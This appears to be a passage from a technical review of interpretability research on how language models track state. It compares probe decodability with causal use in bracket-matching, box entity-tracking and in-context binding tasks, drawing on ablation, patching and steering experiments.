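Deleting a probe's direction may do the most harm at a different layer from the one where the probe is most accurate. Jiang deleted the probe's direction at every layer of three pretrained models fine-tuned on bracket depth. Layer numbers in the table start at 0.

| Model | Most readable layer | Relative loss there | Most damaging layer | Relative loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
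| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 11 | 0.19 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 22 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.21 |
| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 23 | 0.01 | 19 | 0.46 |

Each deletion removed a single direction, so the results show where that direction matters, not where the model needs the state as a whole. In Mamba, the loss fell from 0.46 to 0.01 over the last four layers even as the probe became more accurate. In an earlier version of the analysis, no layer of the pretrained Mamba appeared vulnerable. Jiang traced this to mistakenly applying the deletion to different activations from the ones used to fit the probe.

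### Brackets that a transformer can match without using depth

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head to predict the next bracket in sequences with 20 bracket types. A closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, known as the top of the stack. The model needs to know the type of that bracket, but not how many others are open.

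A linear probe could still read the nesting depth from the activations, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth on ordinary test sequences. When Sharma and colleagues fitted the probe on sequences of up to 64 tokens and applied it to sequences of at least 128, the correlation fell to 0.18. The model's accuracy on brackets that closed ten or more positions after they opened stayed at 99.4% or higher. The model had trained on sequences of up to 512 tokens, so the longer inputs were new only to the probe, and the task didn't require the depth. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that the model's internal state fails long before its answers do.

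Accuracy by position is equally easy to misread. The model's next-token accuracy rose from 25% to 77% near the end of the sequence. Sharma and colleagues attribute this rise to the sequences becoming more predictable as they finish, so it isn't a sign of better tracking. The probes showed no similar rise. The probe for the top of the stack was right nearly 100% of the time throughout the sequence and 97.1% at the end, while the depth probe's correlation stayed between 0.40 and 0.45 with no trend.

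They then compared making deletions from the residual stream with blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener. The distance probe in the table estimates how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure. The vectors have 64 entries.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 2 directions of the distance probe | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| Delete 8 directions | −0.015 | −0.485 |
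| Delete 32 directions | −0.458 | −0.751 |
| Block attention to the matching opener | −0.967 | −0.014 |

Deleting the depth direction had no effect in harder versions of the task. Copying activations from a correct run into a run with an altered opener restored the right answer only when the copied activations came from the second layer's attention or later. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model depends on this attention link, not on depth or distance.

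The attention result is strong, but the deletions don't show that the model doesn't use depth and distance. Sharma and colleagues don't report refitting the probes after the deletions, so both quantities may still have been decodable. They also fitted the probes to the final layer's output, which comes after the attention that finds the opener, so deleting the directions there could not affect that attention. When they removed the same directions from the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the right opener fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The directions therefore seem to help the model find the opener, even if the output layer doesn't need them.

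### When the probes find nothing

Activations can also affect behavior when probes can't read the expected answer from them. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested six language models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. For each task, Nadaf averaged a model's activations on prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average on prompts without them, and added the difference to the activations on new prompts. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, this produced correct answers more than 10% of the time, even though applying the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers had almost never revealed the answer before the addition. A small neural network trained as a probe could read the answer in five of these ten cases, but no decoder Nadaf tried could read it in the other five.

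The added vectors probably carried an instruction to perform the task rather than the answer itself, because they worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. The five unexplained cases therefore show that a layer can carry information the model needs to produce the answer even when a search for the answer there fails, but they don't prove that the models held hidden answers.

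### Comparing probe and task accuracy as sequences lengthen

Any claim that the internal state fails before or after the answers depends on choices about the probe, so researchers should fix its layer and position before looking at long sequences. In Jiang's small Mamba models, several layers tied for the most accurate reading of bracket depth, and the top scorer was layer 2 in two training runs and layer 3 in the other two. Deleting the probe's direction caused a drop of 0.12 to 0.14 at layer 2 and none at layer 3. This looked like a difference between models but came only from the choice of layer. Jiang now uses the earliest layer whose probe is within half a percentage point of the best.

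Probe results also depend on the probe's design. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) examines failed solutions to math problems by models that write out their reasoning. Some solutions became unrecoverable at a particular step, while others could still have reached the right answer from every point checked. One probe rated the unrecoverable solutions as more likely to be correct than the recoverable ones in 76% of comparisons. Another probe on the same hidden states, with different training labels and a different training procedure, did so in 40%.

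Researchers comparing results across lengths should also report whether they refitted the probe at each length, because a probe fitted on short sequences can fail on long ones even when the model still holds the state.

Probe accuracy should also be compared with what simple rules achieve without access to the model. In Jiang's data, guessing bracket depth from position alone is right 24% of the time, compared with 9% for a uniform guess among the 11 possible values. Counting the earlier brackets of each kind predicted the type of the top bracket with 75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Subhnil and colleagues found that no single probe located the step where a solution failed more accurately than a rule based only on the solution's length, which is a reason for caution when using hidden states to identify when a failure occurred. Comparisons between architectures should also match the models'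 task accuracy, because an apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba at 1.4 billion parameters disappeared when Jiang did so.

Finally, the comparison needs a test of whether the model uses the decoded state at the lengths in question, by erasing the state or exchanging it between runs. Jiang's length tests meet only some of these conditions. Jiang fixes the layer and direction at length 40, then deletes that direction at lengths up to 120, using random directions as a control and measuring the loss in accuracy relative to the model's margin over chance at each length. In an earlier version of the paper, this deletion still caused large drops on parity and bracket depth at the longer lengths. But according to Jiang's refit results, deleting one direction doesn't erase the state. The tests also don't measure how well a probe can read the state at each length, so they can't establish whether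 the state or the answers fail first.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* swapped recurrent states between prompts of different lengths in a looped transformer that follows chains of relations in a knowledge graph. Longer prompts impaired the recurrent state even at steps that shorter prompts also contained. Replacing this state with the one from the same loop of a shorter prompt, while keeping the long prompt's representations of the relations, restored the transitions between steps. The impaired state therefore at least partly caused the failures at those steps.

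## Objects moved between boxes: a task solved without a running state

A running state can decay before the answers fail only if the model keeps a running state. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced a task on which pretrained language models seem to get by without one. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". A put adds a new object to a box, a remove takes an object out, and a move transfers it to another box. A short version with two boxes looks like this:

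| Text | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| start | key | cup, hat |
| Put the coin into Box 1. | key, coin | cup, hat |
| Remove the cup from Box 2. | key, coin | hat |
| Move the hat from Box 2 to Box 1. | key, coin, hat | empty |

An answer counts as correct only if it lists every object in the box and no others. Kim and Schuster sorted the results by the number of operations that affect the queried box, because a model can answer questions about an untouched box by copying the first sentence.

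They designed the task after finding that such easy cases had inflated an earlier result. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had trained linear probes on two transformers to read the contents of seven beakers after instructions to pour, mix and drain. The probes were right for about 75% of the beakers. But 62.7% of the probed beakers still had their starting contents, and another 24.9% had just become empty, which can be inferred from a single "drain" instruction. Across these two groups, the probes were right 86.8% of the time. For the remaining 12.4%, which required combining several steps, they were right 3.1% of the time.

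### Early results and the effect of code

GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated a box's starting contents. GPT-3.5 still gave the exact contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the box.

GPT-3.5 had trained on code as well as text, and Kim and Schuster suggested that code teaches a model to follow the values of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this by comparing open models with versions trained further on code. On boxes that at least one operation had changed, code training clearly helped DeepSeek 7B and the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, but Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B gained little. Extra training on mathematics made no consistent difference. For example, Code Llama 34B scored 45.5% on changed boxes, and a version with added mathematics scored 47.9%. However, some of the mathematics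 datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount.

Tang and colleagues studied CodeLlama-13B in the most detail. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly correct, by the number of operations on the queried box.

| Model and prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
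| CodeLlama-13B, no worked examples | 5 | 23 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Same, non-empty boxes only | 13 | 29 | 10 | 16 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no worked examples | 29 | 56 | 27 | 43 | 30 | 50 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, two worked examples | 91 | 74 | 72 | 66 | 69 | 67 | 57 |

The larger model's accuracy declines fairly steadily when it is given two worked examples. Without them, accuracy is low from the first operation, and Tang and colleagues ran their probes in this setting. CodeLlama-13B was much better at naming a correct object first, doing so 91% of the time after a single put and 84% after a single remove. Most of the analyses of single operations use only the cases where its first object was correct.

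### Probing for the contents of every box

Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on the vector at the final "the" of "Box 1 contains the", just before the model names an object. Each set has one probe for each of 100 possible objects:

- A global probe predicts which of the seven boxes holds the object, or that none does.
- A local probe predicts whether the object is in the queried box.
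- A mention probe predicts whether the text has named the object at all.

In the example above, the global probe for the cup should output "none", the local probe "no" and the mention probe "yes". The reported scores cover only objects mentioned in the text, because nearly all of the 100 objects are absent from any given text.

The local probes reached nearly 90% accuracy in CodeLlama-13B, while the global probes stayed below 30%. The mention probes were also accurate, so the final vector contains information about objects in other boxes, but not about which box each one is in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the contents of one box when the question arrives, instead of keeping all seven up to date.

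The gap between the two scores overstates the difference. If objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, randomly guessing an object's box will still give the right answer about whether it is in Box 1 about 76% of the time, because both the guess and the truth are usually some other box. A better measure is how well the local probes identified the objects in the queried box. They detected 63% of those objects, and 57% of the objects they placed in the box belonged there. The final vector therefore holds a usable but incomplete record of even the queried box.

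The global score, however, may reflect no knowledge of the other boxes. A probe that placed the queried box's objects perfectly and guessed among the other six boxes for every other object would be right $1/7 + 6/7 \times 1/6 = 2/7$ of the time, or about 29%.

The models might instead store each box's contents where the text last mentions that box. Tang and colleagues tested this by applying probes at the box numbers in the operations. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes detected 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of their positive predictions were correct. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. However, these probes read only the last layer, where a state that the model used earlier in its computation might no longer be readable.

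### Looking for earlier states across layers

A model could also apply the operations only after the question, one by one in successive layers at the final word. In that case, the queried box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues trained probes for the box's contents before its last operation, before its second-to-last, and so on.

Probe accuracy for the boxes' earlier contents peaked in about the same layers as for their final contents, rather than in earlier layers, and was lower. We would expect this if the model never represents the earlier contents, because contents a few operations apart share many objects, so a probe for one partly succeeds on the other.

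The result is evidence against serial updating, but it doesn't rule out other ways of combining operations. The transformers that Li and colleagues trained on permutations merged neighbouring segments, which also need not produce the earlier states in order. Tracing the parts of the network that affect the answer gives stronger evidence that the models look objects up.

### How the models handle put

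Attention in each layer is divided among many heads, which work independently of one another. Tang and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual heads with their outputs on a text with different objects, and measured how much this changed the probability of the right object. The heads that mattered form a chain:

1. In early layers, heads at an earlier mention of the box record the position of the object listed with it, such as "third in the text".
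2. In middle layers, heads at the box number in the question find the earlier mention and fetch this position.
3. Heads at the final word fetch the position from the box number in the question.
4. In later layers, heads at the final word attend to the object in that position and raise its score.

Other researchers had already found this circuit in models that retrieve fixed pairings. The model uses much of the same circuit for a put. The circuits for a put and for the initial description share many heads in their last two steps but few in their first two. The first-step heads still do a similar job in both circuits, since exchanging them between the circuits preserved accuracy better than exchanging any other group. The same directions in the activations also carry the position in both cases.

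A put operation therefore adds another entry for the model to look up, and CodeLlama-13B often failed to combine the entries. On texts with a single put, it usually listed only the objects from the description or only those from the put, and it gave the complete contents just 19% of the time.

### How the models handle remove

To study how a model keeps a removed object out of its answer, Tang and colleagues compared every object's score with and without the sentence that describes the removal. In CodeLlama-13B, adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text. The removed object gained least, so it fell in the ranking. It also fell, but by less, when it was removed from a box that the question didn't ask about.

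Next, they trained probes to classify every pairing of a box and an object as absent, present or removed. Around layers 5 to 10, both the object's name and the box number in the remove sentence carried this information. Erasing the probe's directions at the object's name brought the removed object back into the answer, but erasing them at the box number did not. The model therefore appears to use a tag on the object that suppresses it regardless of which box the sentence names.

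Deleting a signal can leave the information in place, as Jiang showed. Tang and colleagues also tried erasing the box-number signal across many layers at once, and reversing it instead of erasing it, but the removed object still didn't return. A move combines the two mechanisms, with a suppression tag on the object and a new entry at the destination box.

### Failures that the suppression tag predicts

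In the original task, every object exists only once, so a model that suppresses a removed object everywhere still gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which it should not:

- The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3, so nothing should change.
- Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes only the one in Box 0.
- The text removes the peach from one box and later puts it into another.

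The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the tag at the best single layer restored it in those cases.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B, left out | CodeLlama-13B, restored | Llama-3.1-70B, left out | Llama-3.1-70B, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Put back after removal | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

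Erasing the tag repaired most failures in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the tag causes them. It helped CodeLlama-13B much less with objects that were removed and then put back, where the model must also know that the put came after the remove. Llama-3.1-70B almost always answered correctly for these objects, so it must use some information about order. Its 50% repair rate is based on only a few failures.

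### What could degrade before the answers

For these models, a low score from the global probes doesn't predict whether they will answer correctly. Llama-3.1-70B gives many correct answers in the setting where the full arrangement is poorly decodable. Nor does the low score mean that a once-readable state has degraded. An experimenter who ran only the global probes on a long text and found a wrong answer could easily conclude that the missing state caused the error.

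Other parts of the process could still weaken as the text grows, including the entries in the operations, the tags and the lookup itself. Tang and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy at the box number fell steadily as more operations came before it, while the signal at the object's name stayed about as strong. They suggest that this weakening helps explain why written reasoning improves tracking, since each written step covers a shorter stretch of text. But erasing the signal at the box number had no effect on removals, so the model apparently does not use that signal for removed objects.

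The model uses the activations at the final word to produce its answer, so they must encode the correct contents whenever the answer is correct. It is not known whether the margin between present and absent objects shrinks before accuracy falls. Tang and colleagues sorted the local probe results by the number of operations, but only for questions the model had answered correctly.

The evidence against a running state also has gaps. Probe results were best at the final "the", among the words in the question and the full stop after the last operation, but a probe that reads one vector at a time could miss a state spread over many positions. The probes were also all linear. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an alternative for texts about where people live. One set of probes reads the names and countries, and a binding probe then checks which ones share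 values in a particular part of the activations. Probes of this kind might recover pairings of objects and boxes that a separate linear probe for each object misses.

### When the updates don't name the objects

A model may have little need to keep a running state in the boxes task. Every operation names its objects, so the last sentence that mentions an object gives its location. In the example, the last sentence that mentions the hat moves it to Box 1, so the hat is there regardless of what came earlier.

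Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, found a mechanism in GPT-2 XL that fits this shortcut. In their simpler task, the model predicts where one object is after a few moves. The five attention heads that most influenced the answer attended strongly from the end of the text to the destination in the last move that named the object.

In the permutation tasks, by contrast, an instruction to swap positions 1 and 2 doesn't identify the objects that move, so no single sentence contains the result. Tang and colleagues suspect this is why models trained on permutations combine updates across layers while their own models did not. The permutation models were also trained specifically on their task, so the wording of the updates isn't the only difference.

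Pretrained models have more trouble when updates don't name the objects. Kim and Schuster added an operation that moves the contents of one box to another without listing them, and GPT-3.5's accuracy quickly approached a guessing baseline as operations accumulated. T5, a smaller model, had learned the original task almost perfectly from training examples. When the new operation was included in its training and test data, it made nearly all its mistakes on questions that required interpreting that operation. Rezaee and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on puzzles in which people swap items and the text names the people but not the items. Without written reasoning, the model was right every time after one swap, 58% of the time after two, and 38% after three. Guessing would give about 33%.

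There is some evidence of a carried state in this harder setting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave Gemma-4-26B short histories in which objects changed places through two swaps. They left the text unchanged but replaced the activations at the last swap with those from a history with a different first swap. Depending on the setting, the model's answers then matched the locations from the other history on 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit. Its answers about the first swap were still correct in all 48 histories.

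The activations at the last swap thus seem to carry some of the effect of the earlier one, as a running state would. This evidence is partial and comes from a single model, whose own tracking broke down from three swaps onward. When Dai and Fan let the model write out its reasoning, it went back over the history and undid the edit in 38 of 39 cases, so the original text can override a carried state when the model can work through it again.

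### People and models reading short stories

People also lose track, though this depends more on how much they have to track than on how long ago something happened. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested 48 people on stories of a few sentences about someone tidying a room. The simplest stories had one object and one place, and the hardest had three of each. Participants had up to 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to say where one object ended up.

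People's accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest when they had to supply the location themselves, and from 89% to 76% when they chose between options. Harder stories are also longer, so Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about. The effect of complexity remained after they accounted for the object's position in the story, and how recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. The numbers of objects, places and moves increased together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them causes the difficulty.

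Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed near 100% at every level, including a harder one, with four objects and four places, that human participants weren't tested on. Accuracy hardly changed when invented words replaced the objects' names, so the models weren't relying on where such objects usually belong. When the test compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation, Pythia reached human-level accuracy with only 410 million parameters. The boxes task had seemed to require heavy training on code even in much larger models. However, Pythia's training data contained some code, so the result doesn't show that tracking can develop without it.

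These scores don't show that the models keep a running state either. In the published example stories, the last sentence that moves an object names both the object and its destination, so the shortcut from the boxes task works here too. A transformer can attend to that sentence when it answers the question, whereas a person reading under time pressure has to rely largely on memory. Kim and Schuster similarly write that they would not expect people to remember the contents of all seven boxes, but had no trouble themselves when they could reread the text.

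## Recalling one of many assigned values: wrong answers with the right value still readable

The models in the boxes task looked up a box's contents when the question arrived. Other experiments isolate this lookup by giving a model a text that assigns many values and never changes them, then asking for one of the values. Researchers call the link between a name and its value a binding. The model needs no running state for such a text, so if it answers wrongly, either the right value is no longer available where it forms its answer, or the value is available and the model picks something else.

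### Three ways to find an entry

As in the boxes task, earlier studies of short lists found that the vector at the final position identifies the right entry by its place in the text. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested lists of up to 20 entries and found two more mechanisms. The experiments used pairs of texts like these:

| | Text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. | What does Tim love? |
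| Source of the copied vector | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. | What does Ann love? |

The researchers took the final vector from the second text, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, and copied it into the run on the first text. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

- If the vector holds a position ("second entry"), the model should answer "jam". This is the positional mechanism.
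- If it holds the name in the question (Ann), the model should answer "ale". This is the lexical mechanism.
- If it holds a pointer to the answer word itself (pie), the model should answer "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because each word can attend only to itself and earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't record the link to "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to fetch a pointer to "Tim" from the word "tea". The researchers tested this with a second text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the first. Copying the vector from the second text into the first did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The vector at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer and not yet the answer.

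With 20 entries, position alone largely determined Gemma 2 2B's answers for the first and last entries. For middle entries, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from entries near the indicated position. Eight other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Middle entries also became harder to distinguish with linear probes for position as the list grew from 5 to 20 entries. The position signal therefore becomes less precise as entries are added, but the other two signals can still lead the model to the right entry.

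In the padding test mentioned earlier, extending lists of 3 to 19 entries to the length of a 20-entry list changed the mix of mechanisms only slightly. Much heavier padding had a larger effect. At 10,000 tokens, the lexical signal was weaker, and the positional signal had almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first entry. These results show which signal drives the answer but don't measure how often the answer is right.

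### How many values a model can recall

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured recall directly. Their texts pair $K$ names with one-word tasks and then ask for the task of one name. They define $K_{50}$ as the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from the model's own accuracy on a single pair to chance, which is 4%. For 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, it grew with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

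$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}.$$

Doubling a model's size multiplied its capacity by about 1.8. The 95% confidence interval for the scaling exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, and the models came from only four families.

In a coarser test of larger models, size poorly predicted how many pairs a model could handle. Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters all fell below the halfway point at between 3 and 6 pairs. Qwen2.5 fell below it at 3 pairs with 0.5 billion parameters, 10 with 1.5 billion and 16 with 7 billion, but its 3-billion version reached the test's maximum of 24.

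In eight of these models, 256 tokens of unrelated filler also cut median recall of one pair out of eight from 54% to 20%. Filler lowered recall even when there was only one pair to remember, by about 14% in the median model. The median model kept 96% of its capacity when measured against this lower starting point, but 54% against the original one. The filler seems to have made every lookup less reliable without much changing how recall falls as pairs are added.

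Larger models handle long contexts better. In *When Context Changes* (2026), models of around 70 billion parameters and GPT-4o answered every 320-line prompt correctly when no variable was reassigned. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, two smaller models could recite the relevant evidence with marginal loss until texts reached 30,000 tokens, but their accuracy on the problems fell.

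Recurrent models have a stricter limit. Yarden and colleagues cite a proof that the context length over which these models can reliably retrieve information grows at most linearly with their memory size. But the Mamba models they studied also failed when memory size was not the limiting factor.

A recall curve can't show whether a value was lost or merely unused. Suppose a value remains available with probability $s$, the model uses an available value with probability $a$, and it otherwise guesses with success rate $b$. Its recall is then

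$$p = b + (1-b)\,s\,a.$$

With $b = 0.04$, a recall of 52% means $sa = 0.5$. As Ravulapalli and Chadha point out, the model may have lost half of the values and used the rest, or kept all of the values and used half.

### Not answering and choosing the wrong value

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) used probes to look for this difference inside models. The probes could locate the crucial information in a long text even when the model failed to use it, a pattern the paper calls "know but don't tell". They read only the information's position, not the answer itself.

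Karim and colleagues probed for the assigned value. Each of their prompts sets one variable to a word such as "apple" and a second variable to another word such as "banana", with filler of the same length after each, and ends by asking for the first variable's value. There are about 50 candidate words. If the model's top-scoring token is not one of them, it counts as a failure to answer, while an incorrect candidate counts as a wrong value.

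For the second kind of error, the value margin is the score of the right word minus the highest score of any other candidate. The table shows results with filler that repeats the competing value 12 times.

| Model | Tokens per stretch of filler | Correct answers | Value margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 128 | 99.9% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 256 | 10.7% | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 512 | 0.3% | −7.3 |
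| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 256 | 99.3% | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1,024 | 45.5% | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2,048 | 0% | −3.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 256 | 100% | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 1,024 | 99.8% | 6.6 |

Gemma's margin shrank by a quarter while its accuracy hardly changed, so its output scores were an earlier sign of trouble than its answers.

The type of filler largely determined the type of error. At 512 tokens, 98% of Qwen's errors were wrong candidates when the filler repeated the competing value. When the filler repeated a single neutral token, 99% of its errors were failures to answer. With only one variable and 256 tokens of filler containing a decoy word, the right word scored highest among the candidates 91% of the time, but Qwen answered with it only 24% of the time. In most of those failures, the right value could be read directly from the output scores, without a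 probe.

For errors of the second kind, Karim and colleagues trained a new linear probe at each length. The 74% success rate mentioned earlier was for Qwen's last layer at 256 tokens. At a middle layer, the rate was only 8%. At 512 tokens, the rate for the last layer was 39%.

They express the gap as the ratio of the used to the available information, the two quantities defined earlier:

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

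Here $V$ is the right value, $Y$ the candidate the model prefers and $H$ its final vector. A low $\eta$ would mean that the vector contains much more about the value than the model's choice reveals. They estimate the numerator from accuracy with Fano's inequality. For $M$ equally likely candidates and an error rate $\varepsilon$,

$$I(V;Y) \ge \log M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log(M-1),$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\varepsilon$. In the probing run at 256 tokens, the right word was Qwen's preferred candidate 25.5% of the time, which gives at least 0.45 nats out of a possible 3.9. Putting the probe's 74% into the same formula gives 2.3 nats. Karim and colleagues treat the second figure as a rough guide, because it covers only trials the model got wrong.

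The first figure is also only a lower bound. A model that always swapped "apple" and "banana" in its answers would never be right about either, yet those answers would reveal the value completely. The two figures therefore don't show how much information the output loses.

### Restating the value

Karim and colleagues then restated the correct binding every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. With 2,048 tokens, it raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 0% to 85%. On a more natural task about notes, also with 2,048 tokens of filler, accuracy rose from 43% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 82% to 100% in Gemma-2-9B-it.

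These repairs show that the models can do the task when the binding is nearby. They don't show that the value was available before the repair, because restating it would help whether or not it was. Karim and colleagues also designed controls that insert an irrelevant or incorrect statement in the same format, but they report results only for correct statements.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, ran a similar control on another binding task. They decoded a value from the model's activations and wrote it into the prompt before the question, which raised average accuracy across six models by 20.5 percentage points. Inserting a wrong value in the same format lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, so the value itself mattered, not just the format.

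Karim and colleagues also tried to locate the error inside the models. They paired prompts that differed only in their filler and copied activations from runs with random filler into runs with the competing value. Copying the output of some late attention layers restored up to 36% of the lost margin. Copying the output of the last feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, lowered the margin in Qwen and Gemma. Karim and colleagues conclude that late feed-forward layers corrupt the binding. But if the last feed-forward layer had caused the error in the failing run, replacing its output should have raised the margin.

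### Wrong answers in sixteen models

Ravulapalli and colleagues looked for the same gap in 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each text listed eight names with one-word tasks, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one name. They split the 600 trials in each run into three equal parts, then fitted probes on the first, chose a layer on the second and reported accuracy on the third. They did this because choosing a layer and measuring accuracy on the same trials can inflate a probe's accuracy. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

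Fourteen models made enough errors to analyze. On their wrong answers, the probe identified the right task 32% of the time on average, 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight listed tasks at random. Results ranged from 8% for Pythia-410M to 65% for OPT-1.3B. The probe tended to identify the right task more often on the errors of more accurate models.

A probe might beat the 1/8 baseline just by naming a word that appears in the text, or the most recent one. To test for this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and changed only the name in the question. The probe's answer followed the question in 15 of the 16 models, with an average accuracy of about 50%. But this control also includes trials the models answered correctly. On wrong answers alone, 1/8 is probably too low a baseline. If the model's wrong choice was on the list, a guess that avoids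 it is right 1/7 of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha's capacity study also found that early entries are easier to recall, so the right answer on a failed trial is more likely to be late in the list.

### Steering toward the decoded value

To test whether the decoded value could change the answer, Ravulapalli and colleagues edited the vector $h$ at the probe's layer:

$$h' = h + 0.5\,\lVert h\rVert\,u$$

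Here $u$ is the unit vector from the average activation for the word the model gave to the average for the word the probe decoded. If the two words agree, nothing changes. The method never uses the correct answer, so it can also turn right answers into wrong ones. These tests used six pairs and 256 filler tokens.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Repaired with a random direction | Repaired when steering to the true value |
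|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average. The random direction had much less effect, so the target of the edit matters. But steering adds a preference for a particular word, and the true-value column shows that this often works regardless of what the model would have done by itself. The gains therefore show that the probe's output is useful for correcting answers, but not that the model's ordinary computation uses the direction the probe found.

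Ravulapalli and colleagues found that the output responds to small changes along the binding's direction at least as strongly when the answer is wrong as when it is right. This is evidence against one simple explanation of the errors, that the later layers stop responding to the value.

### Whether the readout fails first

The explanation these studies suggest, that the model retains the value but fails to output it, fits only some of the errors. Across the 14 models, the median probe accuracy on wrong answers is 29%. If the probe could read the value perfectly on a fraction $f$ of errors and performed at chance among eight words on the rest, then $f + (1-f)/8 = 0.29$, which gives $f = 0.19$. On the other four-fifths of errors, the value would be missing or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

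Even where the probe succeeds, the model's scores may contain the same information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example with two possible values, A and B. The score for A is always 0, while the score for B is −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model picks the highest score, so it always answers A. On every error, a probe of the final vector can identify B as the right value, but so can a decoder that sees only the two scores. The information is lost only when the model picks the highest score.

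They tested this on Pythia-1.4B with six pairs, training one decoder on the final vector and another on the scores of the 25 candidate words. On 193 errors under a new prompt wording, the vector decoder was right 14% of the time and the score decoder 18%, with no detectable difference in their prediction loss. Both accuracies are close to the 17% expected from guessing among six words, and each decoder had only 20 training examples per word. The test therefore doesn't support the claim that information is lost at the last step, but it is too weak to rule the claim out. In a related test of six models on Python variables, no probe beat its model's own scores.

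The result also depends heavily on where and how researchers probe. The table shows three measurements on wrong answers from the fully trained Pythia-1.4B.

| Probe | Pairs | Right value decoded | Guessing among listed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, chosen on separate trials | 8 | 64% | 12.5% |
| One layer fixed in advance, separate implementation | 6 | 95% | 17% |
| Final vector, new prompt wording | 6 | 14% | 17% |

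In the first row, "the readout" includes all the layers after the middle one. The value may be linearly readable at the middle layer but no longer at the last, which would be an internal failure before the final step. Karim and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen, where the value was readable only in late layers. Their probe read the last layer, so little computation remained between that layer and the scores.

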